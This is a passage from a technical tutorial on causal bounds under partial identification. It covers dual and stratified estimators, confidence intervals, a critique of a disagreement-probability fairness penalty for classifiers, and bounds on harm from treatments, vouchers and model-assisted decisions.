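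### Bounds that stay valid when the outcome model is wrong

Both estimators target the sharp bounds, and their guarantees depend on how accurate the scores are. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (Ji, Lei and Spector, 2023) prioritizes validity by using the outcome model only to choose among bounds that are valid even if the model is wrong.

The four response types show how this is possible for the share helped.

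| Response type | Helped? | Y1 | 1 − Y0 | Y1 − Y0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Helped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmed | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In every row, Y1 and 1 − Y0 are at least as large as the entry under "Helped?", and Y1 − Y0 is at most as large. So if we use Y1 for some people and 1 − Y0 for others, according to any rule that depends only on their features, the average can't fall below the share helped. For the lower bound, we choose between Y1 − Y0 and 0 in the same way, and the average can't exceed that share. We never need both outcomes for one person, because an experiment gives the averages of Y1 and Y0 separately.

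In the split by age, the best rule for the upper bound uses 1 − Y0 for the younger half (0.60) and Y1 for the older half (0.20), which averages to 0.40. A model that swapped these choices would give (0.70 + 0.40)/2 = 0.55, which is looser than the 0.45 from ignoring age but still a valid upper bound.

The general method covers the average of any function f(Y1, Y0). For a lower bound, it looks for two functions ν1 and ν0 that satisfy

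ν1(y1) + ν0(y0) ≤ f(y1, y0) for all values y1 and y0.

Both functions may vary with a person's features. By weak duality, the average of ν1(Y1) + ν0(Y0) can't exceed the average of f, however the two outcomes are related. Under mild conditions, the best pair of functions reaches the sharp bound exactly, which is called strong duality. For continuous outcomes, the computed pair may be only approximate, and its sum may exceed f for some outcome values. Ji and colleagues then search for the largest excess and subtract half of it from each function, which makes the bound valid again.

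We fit any outcome model on one half of the data and use it to choose the functions. We then average the results on the other half, dividing each person's value by the probability of the treatment they received. Since the functions are fixed by then, this is an ordinary average with an ordinary standard error. For a yes-or-no outcome in an experiment, the calculation is close to the doubly robust one, but it supports a weaker conclusion because the chosen functions may give a bound wider than the sharp one.

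This concession also gets around a 2012 theorem by Keisuke Hirano and Jack Porter that no estimator of a maximum is regular when the maximum's terms are tied. An estimator is regular, roughly, if its errors behave in a stable way when the population changes slightly. Ji and colleagues estimate the bound that belongs to the chosen rule, which doesn't have the corner that a maximum has where its terms tie. They need a margin condition only to show that this bound is close to the sharp one, and their version ignores exact ties because either choice is then equally good. They also show that limiting the average error can be enough, whereas other methods limit the worst error.

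Their simulations illustrate the gain in a related problem, estimating the average effect on people whose outcome would be recorded whether or not they were treated. (Wages, for example, are recorded only for people with jobs.) The fitted model wrongly assumed that outcomes vary equally around their predicted values for everyone. With this model, a plug-in estimator could put the lower bound too high, but the dual estimator did not.

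In an experiment, analysts can try many outcome models and keep the tightest bound if they use a bootstrap that accounts for the search. Ji and colleagues advise against this in observational studies, where researchers must also estimate the treatment probabilities. The bound is then valid only if the product of the errors in the outcome and treatment models shrinks fast enough, or if the bound is loose enough that its slack outweighs the errors. Choosing the tightest interval might select the least accurate model.

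### Learning a few strata

Deja instead forms a few large groups, or strata, for the Tian–Pearl bounds. A poor grouping makes the bounds wider but still valid, as long as the groups are based on variables measured before the treatment. The data come from a randomised preference design, here with three arms: treatment, no treatment and free choice.

The method uses the information bottleneck, a technique for compressing one variable into a few categories that keep as much information as possible about another. It compresses the covariates, and the information to keep concerns the arm, the treatment received and the outcome together. The steps are:

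1. Split the participants into two halves.
2. On one half, fit a logistic regression in each arm. It predicts the outcome in the two assigned arms, and the pair of chosen treatment and outcome in the free-choice arm.
3. Group people whose predictions are similar, whatever their covariates.
4. Put the people in the other half into these strata and compute the bounds from their outcomes.
5. Swap the halves and combine the results.

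Deja tested the method on simulated people from three hidden profiles. In each profile, 85% of people had the same response type: "always" in one, "helped" in another and "never" in the last. Twelve yes-or-no covariates gave noisy clues to the profile, and four were pure noise. Half of the simulations added 12 decoy covariates that formed clear clusters unrelated to response type. The table shows the width of the interval for benefit with strata learned from 1,500 people, leaving aside sampling error in the bounds themselves.

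| Grouping | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Clusters of similar covariates | 0.149 | 0.253 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.149 | 0.155 |
| Clusters of similar predictions | 0.150 | 0.157 |
| Groups by predicted treatment effect | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| All covariates, with exact probabilities | 0.130 | 0.130 |

The bottleneck strata achieved 85% of the available narrowing without decoys and 80% with them. With 300 people, the figures were 57% and 48%. They also fell when the profiles were less distinct. When only 60% of each profile had the same response type, the figures were 71% and 57% with 1,500 people, and 17% and 10% with 300.

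The bottleneck itself contributes little, since ordinary clustering of the same predictions does almost as well. Grouping people by their predicted outcomes in all three arms matters more. Clustering by covariates fails once the decoys dominate. Grouping by predicted effect fails because it mixes the "always" and "never" profiles, in which the treatment has the same average effect. Separately, each profile has a low upper bound, because few people in the "never" profile would do well with treatment and few in the "always" profile would do badly without it. Neither condition holds in a mixed group, so its upper bound is higher.

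Deja also proves that the width lost is at most a constant times the square root of the information the strata discard. In the simulations, this limit was never below 0.170, while no grouping could have lost more than 0.125. The theorem therefore supports the choice of what to preserve but is little help in estimating the loss in a given study.

Stratifying the data does not remove the bias that comes from estimating maxima and minima. Deja corrects for this bias by using one half of the data to choose the binding terms for each stratum and the other half to compute their values. Choosing the wrong terms then makes the interval too wide, as with the dual method. These are the average interval widths with decoys.

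| | 300 people | 1,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| True width for the learned strata | 0.194 | 0.155 |
| Plug-in estimate | 0.157 | 0.147 |
| Estimate with terms chosen on separate data | 0.260 | 0.174 |

The evidence comes only from simulations whose design suits the method. The covariates are independent within each profile, which favours logistic regression, and the number of strata always equals the true number of profiles. Deja did not compare the strata with the dual method on the same data, so we don't know which gives narrower intervals in practice.

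### Intervals for the range and for the true value

Correcting the bias does not remove sampling error, which researchers report as a confidence interval. For a partially identified quantity, they can design the interval to contain either the whole range between the true bounds or only the true value, which lies somewhere in that range.

Suppose the estimated bounds are 0.20 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.02 and no bias. To contain the whole range with 95% confidence, we can extend it by 1.96 standard errors at each end, to 0.161 and 0.439, which leaves a 2.5% chance of missing each end. Extending it by 1.645 standard errors, to 0.167 and 0.433, is enough to contain the true value alone with 95% confidence, because the true value can't be at both ends at once. If it is at the lower end, the interval can realistically miss it only by starting too high, which happens 5% of the time.

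This shortcut fails when the range is short compared with the standard errors, because the interval can then miss the true value on either side. In 2004, Guido Imbens and Charles Manski proposed an interval that corrects for this by moving the multiplier towards 1.96 as the range shrinks. Deja cautions that their interval can still contain the true value too rarely when the range is almost a single point, but says that a later version by Jörg Stoye avoids the problem.

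Deja's simulations show how much the bias of plug-in bounds affects confidence intervals. In the main experiment, nominal 95% intervals built on plug-in bounds contained the true share helped at least 93% of the time in every setting, but the true share was well inside the range in these simulations. Other populations with the same observable data have their true share at one end, so an interval for the true value should also contain each end 95% of the time. Plug-in intervals did so in 78.5% to 100% of samples, depending on the grouping method and sample size, and in one setting in only 66.5%. When the binding terms were chosen on separate data, the intervals contained each end in 93.0% to 100% of samples, and in 90.0% in the worst setting.

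The better coverage requires wider intervals. With decoys and 300 people, the average width was 0.477 with learned strata and separately chosen terms, compared with 0.427 for a plug-in interval that used no strata. With 1,500 people, the average width was 0.265 with learned strata and 0.335 for the plug-in interval. In the setting most favourable to learned strata, they began to shorten the interval somewhere between 600 and 900 people. For smaller studies, Deja recommends reporting the bounds without covariates.

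### Errors that no interval includes

None of these corrections fixes a false assumption about the confounder. The doubly robust estimator needs only one of its two models to be correct, but both models describe observed data, and both can be correct while motivation still affects who attends the course. When we applied the plug-in algorithm to the attendance survey, for example, we estimated that the share helped was between 0.30 and 0.60, although the true share is at most 0.30. A larger survey would only estimate the same wrong range more precisely. With a million respondents, a 95% confidence interval for the range would run from about 0.298 to 0.601, and almost every value in it would still be too high.

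Likewise, in a sensitivity analysis, a confidence interval for the bounds at Λ = 1.5 allows for sampling error but not for the possibility that the true Λ is 2.3. Deja's intervals do allow for hidden confounding among people who choose their own treatment, because the other two arms are randomised. But if a treatment works differently when people choose it, the bounds can be wrong whichever strata are used.

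## Can the bounds be used to train a classifier that treats individuals fairly?

A program that learns from past hiring decisions can learn to treat applicants differently because of their gender. Chikahara and colleagues try to prevent this by adding a bound on the disagreement probability to the quantity the program minimises in training.

Experts first decide which pathways in the causal graph are unfair. In the hiring example, gender may fairly affect the decision through physical strength M, but not directly or through the number of children D. The two decisions to compare are again Y(0), which an applicant would get as a woman, and Y(1, D(1), M(0)), which the same applicant would get as a man with the strength they would have as a woman.

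Chikahara and colleagues define the probability of individual unfairness as the chance that these two decisions differ. It is the disagreement probability for this pair of potential outcomes. In this section, a and b are the acceptance rates P(Y(0)=1) and P(Y(1, D(1), M(0))=1).

### Why a zero average effect is not enough

A 2018 method by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser keeps the average effect, b − a, close to zero. In an invented population, half of the applicants are strong, and changing an applicant's gender would not change whether they are strong. One program accepts strong applicants and rejects the rest. Another accepts women who are strong and men who are not. For both programs, a and b are 0.5, so the average effect is zero. But changing an applicant's gender never changes the first program's decision and always changes the second's.

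Chikahara and colleagues take a stricter criterion from a 2019 paper by Yongkai Wu and others. It requires the average effect to be zero among people with identical recorded features. The second program fails it, because being a man hurts every strong applicant and helps all the others. But the criterion is hard to check when an unfair pathway runs through a feature such as D, because a woman's file contains the number of children she has but not the number she would have as a man.

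Some methods fill this gap by assuming additive noise, meaning that each feature equals a function of its causes plus a random term that gender doesn't affect. Being a man rather than a woman then changes the number of children by the same amount for everyone with the same qualifications. The assumption is a form of rank preservation, and the data can't confirm it.

Chikahara and colleagues avoid the assumption by aiming for a disagreement probability of zero. If the two decisions are the same for everyone, the average effect is zero in every group, however finely we divide people. This condition is stricter than the 2019 criterion, because the average effect in a group can be zero even when some members gain and others lose.

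A disagreement probability that is small but not zero gives much weaker protection. If it is 5%, the program could be unfair to every member of a group that makes up 5% of applicants.

### A bound based on two acceptance rates

The sharp upper bound on the disagreement probability is min{a + b, 2 − a − b}. Chikahara and colleagues use a looser one:

P(Y(0) ≠ Y(1, D(1), M(0))) ≤ 2[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

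The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two decisions would disagree if they were independent. By the theorem, the true probability of disagreement is at most twice this value, however the decisions are related.

To prove it, we only need to show that the right-hand side is never below the sharp bound. Suppose first that a + b ≤ 1. The sharp bound is then a + b, and the right-hand side is 2(a + b) − 4ab, so we need 4ab ≤ a + b. This follows in two steps:

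- 4ab ≤ (a + b)², because the difference between the two sides is (a − b)², which can't be negative;
- (a + b)² ≤ a + b, because a + b is at most 1.

If a + b > 1, we can count rejections instead of acceptances. This replaces a with 1 − a and b with 1 − b, leaves both bounds unchanged, and takes us back to the first case.

The proof also shows how much the looser bound loses. For a + b ≤ 1, dividing it by the sharp bound gives

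2 − 4ab/(a + b).

This ratio is never above 2, and it equals 1 only at a = b = 0.5.

| a | b | Sharp bound | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.64 |

Chikahara extends the method in a doctoral dissertation, *Causal Inference for Scientific Discoveries and Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, and states there that the theorem holds with equality when both rates are 0 or both are 1. The second of the two invented programs shows that equality can also hold when both rates are 0.5.

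Chikahara and colleagues defend the factor of 2 by comparing it with a general result from optimisation, which would give a factor of 200. The more relevant comparison is with the sharp bound, which they prove in their appendix. The product has the advantage of being smooth, whereas the sharp bound has a kink where a + b = 1. But the product is also flat at a = b = 0.5, so a penalty based on it does not help move a program that starts exactly there.

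### Training with the penalty

The program has adjustable parameters θ, and training chooses them to minimise

(1/n) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λG, where G = â(1 − b̂) + b̂(1 − â).

L measures the error in predicting past decisions, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty G. The rates â and b̂ are the weighted averages, described earlier, of the program's outputs. Both depend on θ, so the computer can adjust the parameters step by step to reduce the error and the penalty together.

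As λ grows, the penalty forces (a, b) towards (0, 0) or (1, 1). Chikahara and colleagues present this as the guarantee of individual fairness, and contrast it with the average-effect method, which always allows a = b = 0.5. But it also limits how many people the program can accept. We can write G as

(1 − b)·a + b·(1 − a),

which is a weighted average of a and 1 − a, so it can't be smaller than the lesser of the two. By the same argument, it can't be smaller than the lesser of b and 1 − b. If we want to guarantee a disagreement probability of at most 10%, G must be at most 0.05, and both acceptance rates must then be at most 5% or both at least 95%.

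A penalty of exactly zero means that everyone gets the same decision. Both a and b are weighted averages of the program's outputs, a over the women's files and b over the men's, and all the weights are positive. Such an average is zero only if every output is zero, so if a and b are both 0, the program rejects every applicant.

The first invented program, which accepts strong applicants of either gender, is therefore a problem for the method. It ignores gender and children, so it never treats anyone unfairly along the chosen pathways, but its bound is 1, the same as for the program that always reverses its decision. Any formula that uses only a and b would give these programs the same value.

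### Who benefits from small weights?

According to Chikahara's dissertation, the penalty does not force a program to give everyone the same decision. The weights differ from person to person, so the program can make the penalty small by controlling its decisions about people with large weights.

This is correct as long as the penalty is small but not zero. However, the men with small weights are those whose strength is rare among women with the same qualifications and children, so accepting them adds little to the penalty.

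Suppose half of all applicants are men, and 50% of men but only 2% of women are strong. Here are two programs that use only gender and strength.

| Program accepts | a | b | True disagreement | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strong applicants | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.078 |
| Strong men only | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.040 |

The second program rejects every strong woman because she is a woman, and its penalty is about half the first program's.

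The example reflects a general pattern. Whenever b is below 0.5, lowering a lowers G, because G changes by 1 − 2b for each unit of change in a. Suppose a fair program would accept 30% of people whether they were men or women. Its penalty is 0.42. If we change the program so that it would accept only 10% of people if they were women, the penalty falls to 0.34, even though at least 20% of people now get a different decision because of their gender.

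Replacing the product with the sharp bound would not help, since a + b also falls when the program rejects more women. Rejecting more people lowers the maximum possible unfairness even when it increases the actual unfairness. Also penalising the average effect |b − a| would discourage the worst cases, because the average effect is the sharp lower bound on the disagreement probability.

### Applying the bound within groups

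Covariates narrow bounds, as shown earlier, so a better remedy is to group applicants by their qualifications and by the strength they would have as women. The unfair pathways don't affect either feature. We then apply the sharp bound to the two acceptance rates within each group and average the results.

For the program that accepts all strong applicants, both rates are 1 among people who would be strong as women and 0 among everyone else. The bound is 0 in each group, so the average is 0. For the program that accepts strong women and weak men, one rate is 1 and the other is 0 in each group, so the average is 1. The grouped bound is correct for both programs, even though both rates are one half across the whole population in each case.

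To compute the grouped penalty, we take each woman's file and average the program's outputs over the numbers of children that men with her qualifications have. This gives b for her group, and averaging over women's numbers of children instead gives a. Unlike the weighting method, this requires a model of the number of children, but it needs no stronger assumption about hidden variables. If the program returns probabilities, the grouped penalty also pushes each output towards 0 or 1, which restricts the program less than pushing every output towards the same value. Neither the paper nor the dissertation tests this version.

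### Accuracy on synthetic, credit and census data

Chikahara and colleagues tested the original penalty on three data sets. The first simulates applicants for a physically demanding job. The second contains records of 1,000 loan applicants in Germany and is used to predict whether each is a good credit risk. The unfair pathways in this data set are the direct one and those through savings, bank balance and housing. The third is Adult, the census data mentioned earlier, which is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

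They compared the penalty with four other approaches. The first uses no fairness constraint. The second, by Nabi and Shpitser, controls only the average effect. The third, by Silvia Chiappa and Thomas Gillam, assumes additive noise and replaces the unfair features with simulated values. The last trains the program without gender or any other feature on an unfair pathway.

The dissertation repeats the tests with 20 random splits of the data. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of a small neural network. The first row, calculated from the dissertation's description of the data, is the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

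| | Simulated applicants | German credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the more common outcome | 53 | 70 | 75 |
| No fairness constraint | 88.0 | 77.1 | 83.2 |
| Average effect only | 84.5 | 71.9 | 80.3 |
| Disagreement penalty | 80.1 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| Additive noise | 75.3 | 75.1 | 74.2 |
| Features removed | 76.6 | 71.1 | 74.8 |

On the Adult data, the penalised program is no more accurate than predicting a low income for everybody. We should expect this, because a penalty close to zero requires nearly the same prediction for everyone. The program's scores are still somewhat informative, since a randomly chosen high earner gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner about 62% of the time, compared with 80% for the unconstrained program and 50% for guessing.

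The 2021 paper reports that, with logistic regression, the penalised program had a significantly lower error on Adult (24.8%, interval 24.1% to 25.5%) than the program with features removed (26.6%, interval 25.9% to 27.3%). But always predicting a low income would be wrong for about 25% of people, so the program with features removed did worse than a constant prediction. The German test used only 100 people, and the penalised program's error could be anywhere from 18% to 32%, a range that includes the 30% error of calling everyone a good risk.

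The results on simulated applicants are better. The program is right 80% of the time, compared with 53% for always making the same decision, and its true disagreement probability is about 6%. We know the true value because the simulation specifies what each applicant would be like as a man and as a woman.

Small weights may explain part of this success. In the simulation, being a man adds 3 units of strength. More than a third of applicants have middling qualification scores, and among them this shift is so large that men and women with the same qualifications never have the same strength. Weighting requires such overlap. Without it, the correct weight for these men is zero, so the program can accept any number of them without raising b. Checking whether it accepts more of them would require acceptance rates by gender, which neither the paper nor the dissertation reports.

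### Unfairness measures and the test of tightness

Chikahara and colleagues also measured unfairness in four ways: the average effect, how much that effect varies between groups with the same features, the product bound, and the true disagreement probability. For the real data, they could compute only the average effect and the bound. The disagreement penalty brought all available measures close to zero, while the average-effect constraint brought only the average effect close to zero and left the bound large. When they raised λ from 0 to 2 on the Adult data, accuracy fell faster with the disagreement penalty than with the average-effect constraint.

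The paper says the large bound casts "much doubt" on the fairness of the average-effect method. The dissertation is more careful and notes that a high upper bound doesn't necessarily mean anyone was treated unfairly. Any program that accepts a moderate share of people has a high bound, and this must also apply to the program with features removed. Yet both works report that all four of its measures are zero. The true disagreement probability is zero, but the bound would be zero only if the program gave everyone the same decision, which is hard to reconcile with its 77% accuracy on simulated applicants.

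The simulation is also a strange test of the additive-noise method, because being a man adds exactly one child for everybody in it. Subtracting one child from a man's file would recover the missing value exactly, as an additive model implies. Chikahara and colleagues attribute the method's poor result to noise that is multiplied by the applicant's qualifications, but it may have failed because the version they used draws a new random term for each person instead of inferring it from the person's file. On other simulated data that satisfy the additive-noise assumption, the two methods had almost the same accuracy, 72.3% and 72.5%.

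Chikahara and colleagues tested how tight their bound is by training another program with the true disagreement probability as its penalty, which is possible only in a simulation. In the dissertation's version, this program had a disagreement probability of 3.2% and an accuracy of 79.2%, while the program that used the product bound had 6.0% and 80.1%. They conclude that the bound is an effective substitute for the true probability.

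I think these figures show only that, with the same λ, the substitute left about twice as much unfairness and raised accuracy by one point. The test doesn't show that the bound is tight, which would require comparing the bound's value with the true probability for the same program.

### When the causal graph is uncertain

All of these results assume that the causal graph is known. The dissertation relaxes this assumption by computing the penalty under several candidate graphs and averaging. If one of the candidates is correct, the true penalty is at most the average times the number of candidates. With five candidates, for example, an average of 0.01 guarantees a true penalty of at most 0.05.

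Chikahara tried this on records of people scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, with race as the sensitive feature. Only one of the five graphs allowed a person's age, gender and criminal record to affect the score, as they do in reality. Averaging over all five gave 63.4% accuracy, compared with 63.1% using the correct graph alone and 67.6% without any constraint.

The product bound fell from 0.886 without a constraint to between 0.20 and 0.26 with the penalties. A bound of 0.26 means that G is 0.13, so each of the two rates of predicted reoffending must be within 13 percentage points of 0% or 100%. About 47% of the people in the data reoffended.

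### A penalty for intervals

With a hidden confounder, a and b may themselves be known only up to intervals. Suppose a lies between l₀ and u₀, and b between l₁ and u₁. Chikahara and colleagues replace the penalty with

G = u₁(1 − l₀) + (1 − l₁)u₀.

The first term is the largest possible value of b(1 − a), and the second is the largest possible value of a(1 − b). The new penalty is therefore at least as large as the old one for every pair of rates in the intervals, and twice its value bounds disagreement. This bound is looser than necessary because the first term uses the highest b and the lowest a, while the second uses the lowest b and the highest a, and no population can have both.

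Chikahara and colleagues use the mediator bounds of Miles and colleagues for the intervals. These bounds are sums of minima and maxima, which have kinks where a different entry becomes the smallest or largest, so the usual guarantees that training will converge don't apply. Chikahara and colleagues mention this problem and leave smoother bounds to future work.

Flat stretches in the penalty are a bigger obstacle than kinks. Suppose there are ten equally common levels of strength, and the program accepts half of the people at every level. Each minimum is then min{0.1, 0.5} = 0.1 and each maximum is max{0, 0.1 + 0.5 − 1} = 0, so both intervals run from 0 to 1 and G is 2. G is still 2 if the program accepts 40% or 60% at every level. The penalty changes only when some acceptance rate falls below 10% or rises above 90%, so until then it gives no indication of which way to adjust the parameters.

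The log-sum-exp function, which we used earlier to smooth a minimum, would remove the kinks. It would also give the flat stretches a slight slope, but at sharper settings this slope is far too small to guide training.

### The test with a hidden confounder

Chikahara and colleagues tested the interval penalty on simulated data in which a hidden variable H affects past decisions and an observed feature R, such as previous manual work. Only the direct pathway from gender to the decision counts as unfair. The interval penalty brought the disagreement probability closer to zero than the original penalty or the average-effect method did.

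| Accuracy in per cent | 2021 paper | Dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 97.2 | 89.1 |
| Average effect only | 96.3 | 87.5 |
| Original penalty | 96.1 | 86.0 |
| Interval penalty | 95.7 | 85.1 |
| Features removed | 94.0 | 83.8 |
| Additive noise | 93.8 | 84.2 |

If the equations in the 2021 paper are correct, about 96% of the simulated applicants were accepted, so accepting everyone would have done as well as using the interval penalty. The dissertation's data are a harder test because only 76% of outcomes are positive.

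The last two methods in the table eliminate unfairness in this test because they either don't use gender or treat everyone as having the same gender. Chikahara and colleagues describe the interval penalty as a better balance between fairness and accuracy. It is 1 to 2 points more accurate than those two methods, but it allows some direct influence of gender, which is the only unfair influence in this test.

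### What can a hidden confounder do to a program's decisions?

The interval penalty solves a problem that the program in this test doesn't have. As in the earlier manual-work example, the program can't respond to H and only the direct effect of gender is unfair, so we can change the gender in the women's files and run the program again. Nothing hidden affects gender in this graph, so the share of decisions that change is the exact disagreement probability for the whole population. (If the program uses random numbers, it should use the same ones in both runs.)

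One way a hidden variable can still cause problems is by linking a feature on an unfair pathway with one on a fair pathway. General health, for instance, may affect both strength and the number of children. The rate b depends on how D(1) and M(0) occur together in the same person, which no dataset records.

Suppose a program accepts strong applicants without children, whatever their gender. Among women, 30% are strong, and 12% are strong and childless. Among men, 60% are childless. If nothing hidden links strength and childlessness, b is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. If a hidden factor links them, the Fréchet inequalities put b between 0 and 0.30. Only b has to be bounded, because nothing confounds gender and a is therefore still exactly 0.12.

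The disagreement probability in this example lies between 0 and 0.30, because the program rejects people without the required strength regardless of how many children they have. Putting the same intervals into Chikahara and colleagues' penalty gives G = 0.30 × 0.88 + 1 × 0.12 = 0.384, and a bound of 0.768. Most of that width comes from ignoring how the program works, even though its developer knows this.

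The second problem arises when gender is associated with hidden causes of the other features. This can happen even though few things influence a person's sex, because the data include only people who applied. For example, if women apply for physically demanding jobs only when they are unusually strong, female applicants are a poor guide to what male applicants would be like as women.

In that case, a also needs an interval. Without further assumptions, the interval is as wide as the share of men among the applicants. A limit on the strength of the confounding can narrow it. Suppose half of the applicants are women, the program accepts 42% of them, and a person's potential decision as a woman can shift the odds of being a woman by a factor of at most 1.5. The sensitivity formula used for the job course then implies that the program would accept between 28% and 61% of the men if they were women,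 so a lies between 0.35 and 0.52. A developer could put these limits into the interval penalty, but the penalty would still favour giving everyone the same decision.

### Other ways to measure and remove unfairness

The 2019 work by Wu and colleagues is the closest alternative to the disagreement penalty. According to Chikahara and colleagues, it bounds the average effect among people with identical features when the data don't determine that effect, but it only measures unfairness and doesn't train a fair program. Its bounds address the right comparison, since a program that accepts all strong applicants has no effect in any group. A training method could penalise the largest absolute effect that such bounds allow, but it would still miss gains and losses that cancel out among people with identical features.

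*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) divides the increase in prediction loss among the causal pathways that a fairness rule blocks. For each pathway, it computes the ratio of the reduction in discrimination to the increase in loss. It also provides a neural-network method for training predictors under such rules. An employer could use the ratio to see, for example, whether blocking the influence of gender through children reduces accuracy more than blocking its direct influence.

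The ratio is informative only if the measure of discrimination falls when discrimination falls. The product bound would be a bad choice, since an employer can lower it by rejecting more women. The average effect doesn't have this defect, but it misses unfair decisions that cancel each other out. The grouped bound would be a better choice when the features on the fair pathways are well measured.

In a talk on this line of work, *Accurate and Fair Machine Learning based on Causality*, Chikahara (2022) lists proxy variables and partial identification as helpful when confounders are hidden, but calls such settings an open problem.

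## What have the bounds shown about harm, benefit and responsibility?

Researchers in fair classification try to minimise a bound, but doctors, courts and policymakers usually want to use bounds to decide whether a treatment harms some people, which group should be treated first, or whether a product caused an injury. The bounds support a conclusion only if it holds for every value between them.

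### Harm behind a favourable average

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) bounds the share of people whom a change of treatment makes worse off, using data from an experiment or from a study with no hidden confounder. Let a(x) and b(x) be the success rates without and with the treatment among people with covariates x. The sharp lower and upper bounds are the averages over x of max{0, a(x) − b(x)} and min{a(x), 1 − b(x)}, the same within-group Fréchet bounds we used for the job course.

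The lower bound is the sum of the average losses in the groups that do worse with the treatment, weighted by group size. Researchers can therefore prove harm from an experiment only by finding a recognisable group that does worse on average with the treatment.

Kallus's estimator first predicts which people have a negative average effect, then estimates their average loss from separate data. A poor prediction loosens the bound but does not invalidate it, as in the dual method that Ji and colleagues published a year later. Outside an experiment, the bound is protected in this way only if the model of treatment or the model of outcomes is correct.

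Kallus applied the estimator to a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits or counselling from a public or private provider. The outcome was having a job within six months. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the employment rate, so a policymaker might well approve it. Without covariates, the lower bound on harm was zero. With them, the bound and its lower confidence limit were both above zero, so the switch must leave some people without a job they would otherwise have found within six months. The same was true of switching from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. Kallus describes the covariates as somewhat uninformative, so the analysis could show that some people would be harmed but not that the harm was small.

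Harm is harder to prove when each group gets the treatment that works better for it on average, because the lower bound on harm compared with the opposite assignment is always zero. The upper bound is the average of min{a(x), b(x), 1 − a(x), 1 − b(x)}, which is also the width of the Fréchet intervals. In the job-course example, this policy sends only the younger half on the course. Up to 25% of people might do better under the opposite assignment, but perhaps nobody would. Sending everyone on the course would harm at least 20% of people.

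Kallus also shows that, for a yes-or-no outcome, the share harmed and the average effect determine how the worst-affected people fare. If we ignore age, the bounds put the share harmed by the job course between 5% and 50%. The course therefore lowers employment among the worst-affected tenth of people by between 50 and 100 percentage points.

### Who should get a vaccine first?

Wide intervals can still show which of two groups would benefit more if they do not overlap. In a 2022 example by Scott Mueller, Ang Li and Judea Pearl, a vaccine benefits between 20% and 57% of one age group and between 10% and 55% of another. These intervals overlap, so they don't show which group would benefit more. Tighter bounds of 20% to 40% for the first group and 40% to 55% for the second show that the second should go first if doses are limited and the aim is to benefit as many people as possible.

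But the tighter bounds also imply substantial harm in the second group. The original lower bound of 10% means that the average effect in this group is at most 10 points. If the vaccine benefits at least 40% of the group, it must harm at least 30%. In the first group, harm could be zero. Someone who counts harm as well as benefit might therefore prioritize the first group.

### Harm through separate pathways

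*Path-specific harm decomposition*, published in September 2026, divides harm into direct harm and indirect harm through a mediator, M. If higher outcomes are better, a treatment directly harms a person when Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0)), and indirectly harms them when Y(1, M(1)) < Y(1, M(0)). The shares of people harmed through each pathway need not add up to the total share harmed. Suppose a treatment harms half of the patients directly but makes up for it through the mediator, and does the reverse for the other half. Each pathway then harms 50% of patients, although the treatment harms nobody overall.

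The paper applies this idea to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered low-income families housing vouchers. The mediator is neighbourhood poverty, and the outcome is adults' psychological distress.

| Harm from the voucher offer | Estimated bounds on the share harmed | Range allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Through neighbourhood poverty | 0.042 to 0.935 | 0 to 0.969 |
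| By other routes | 0.319 to 0.459 | 0.274 to 0.542 |
| Total | 0.337 to 0.482 | 0.310 to 0.517 |

The paper concludes that the offer harmed at least 27% of participants by routes other than neighbourhood poverty, even though adults' mental health improved on average. This conclusion depends on cross-world independence and on no hidden variable affecting both neighbourhood and distress. The second assumption may fail, because families chose where to move, and a parent's health could affect both that choice and later distress. The bounds on total harm don't need either assumption, because the offer was made at random.

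The total interval is suspiciously narrow, however. Its lower end, 0.337, is the largest gap by which the offer makes poor mental health more common, averaged over people with different covariates. One minus its upper end is 0.518, which is the average largest gap in the other direction. For any one kind of person, the two gaps can't add up to more than 1, and here their averages add up to 0.855. If distress among similar people followed a bell curve with the same spread with and without the offer, the offer would have to shift the curve by nearly three standard deviations on average. Such a large effect from a voucher offer is hard to believe. Estimation error seems more likely, although in the paper's simulations the estimator tended to make intervals too wide.

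### Decisions made with a model's advice

Developers often update a predictive model after a trial, and repeating the trial for every version is rarely feasible. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use earlier trials to bound the effect of a new model. They assume that, all else being equal, a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. They also make an assumption that relates outcomes to the model's accuracy in each subgroup, and they interpret this relationship in terms of how much people trust the model.

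A simplified example shows how the assumption about correct predictions helps. Suppose a hospital has tested a model that warns doctors about high-risk patients and now has a new version.

| Prediction by the new version | Share of patients | Did well with the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 80% | 70% |
| Correct, previously wrong | 15% | 50% |
| Wrong, previously correct | 5% | 60% |

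Overall, 66.5% of patients did well with the old version. If doctors respond to unchanged predictions as before, between 56% and 76% would do well with the new one. The assumption puts the rate in the second row at 50% or more and the rate in the third row at 60% or less, which narrows the range to 63.5–74%. The hospital still can't tell whether the update helps, but it can rule out a loss of more than 3 percentage points.

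In a simulation, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues obtained more informative bounds than earlier methods did. But the assumption can fail even when a model is accurate, because a correct warning might lead to a risky operation that doesn't help the patient.

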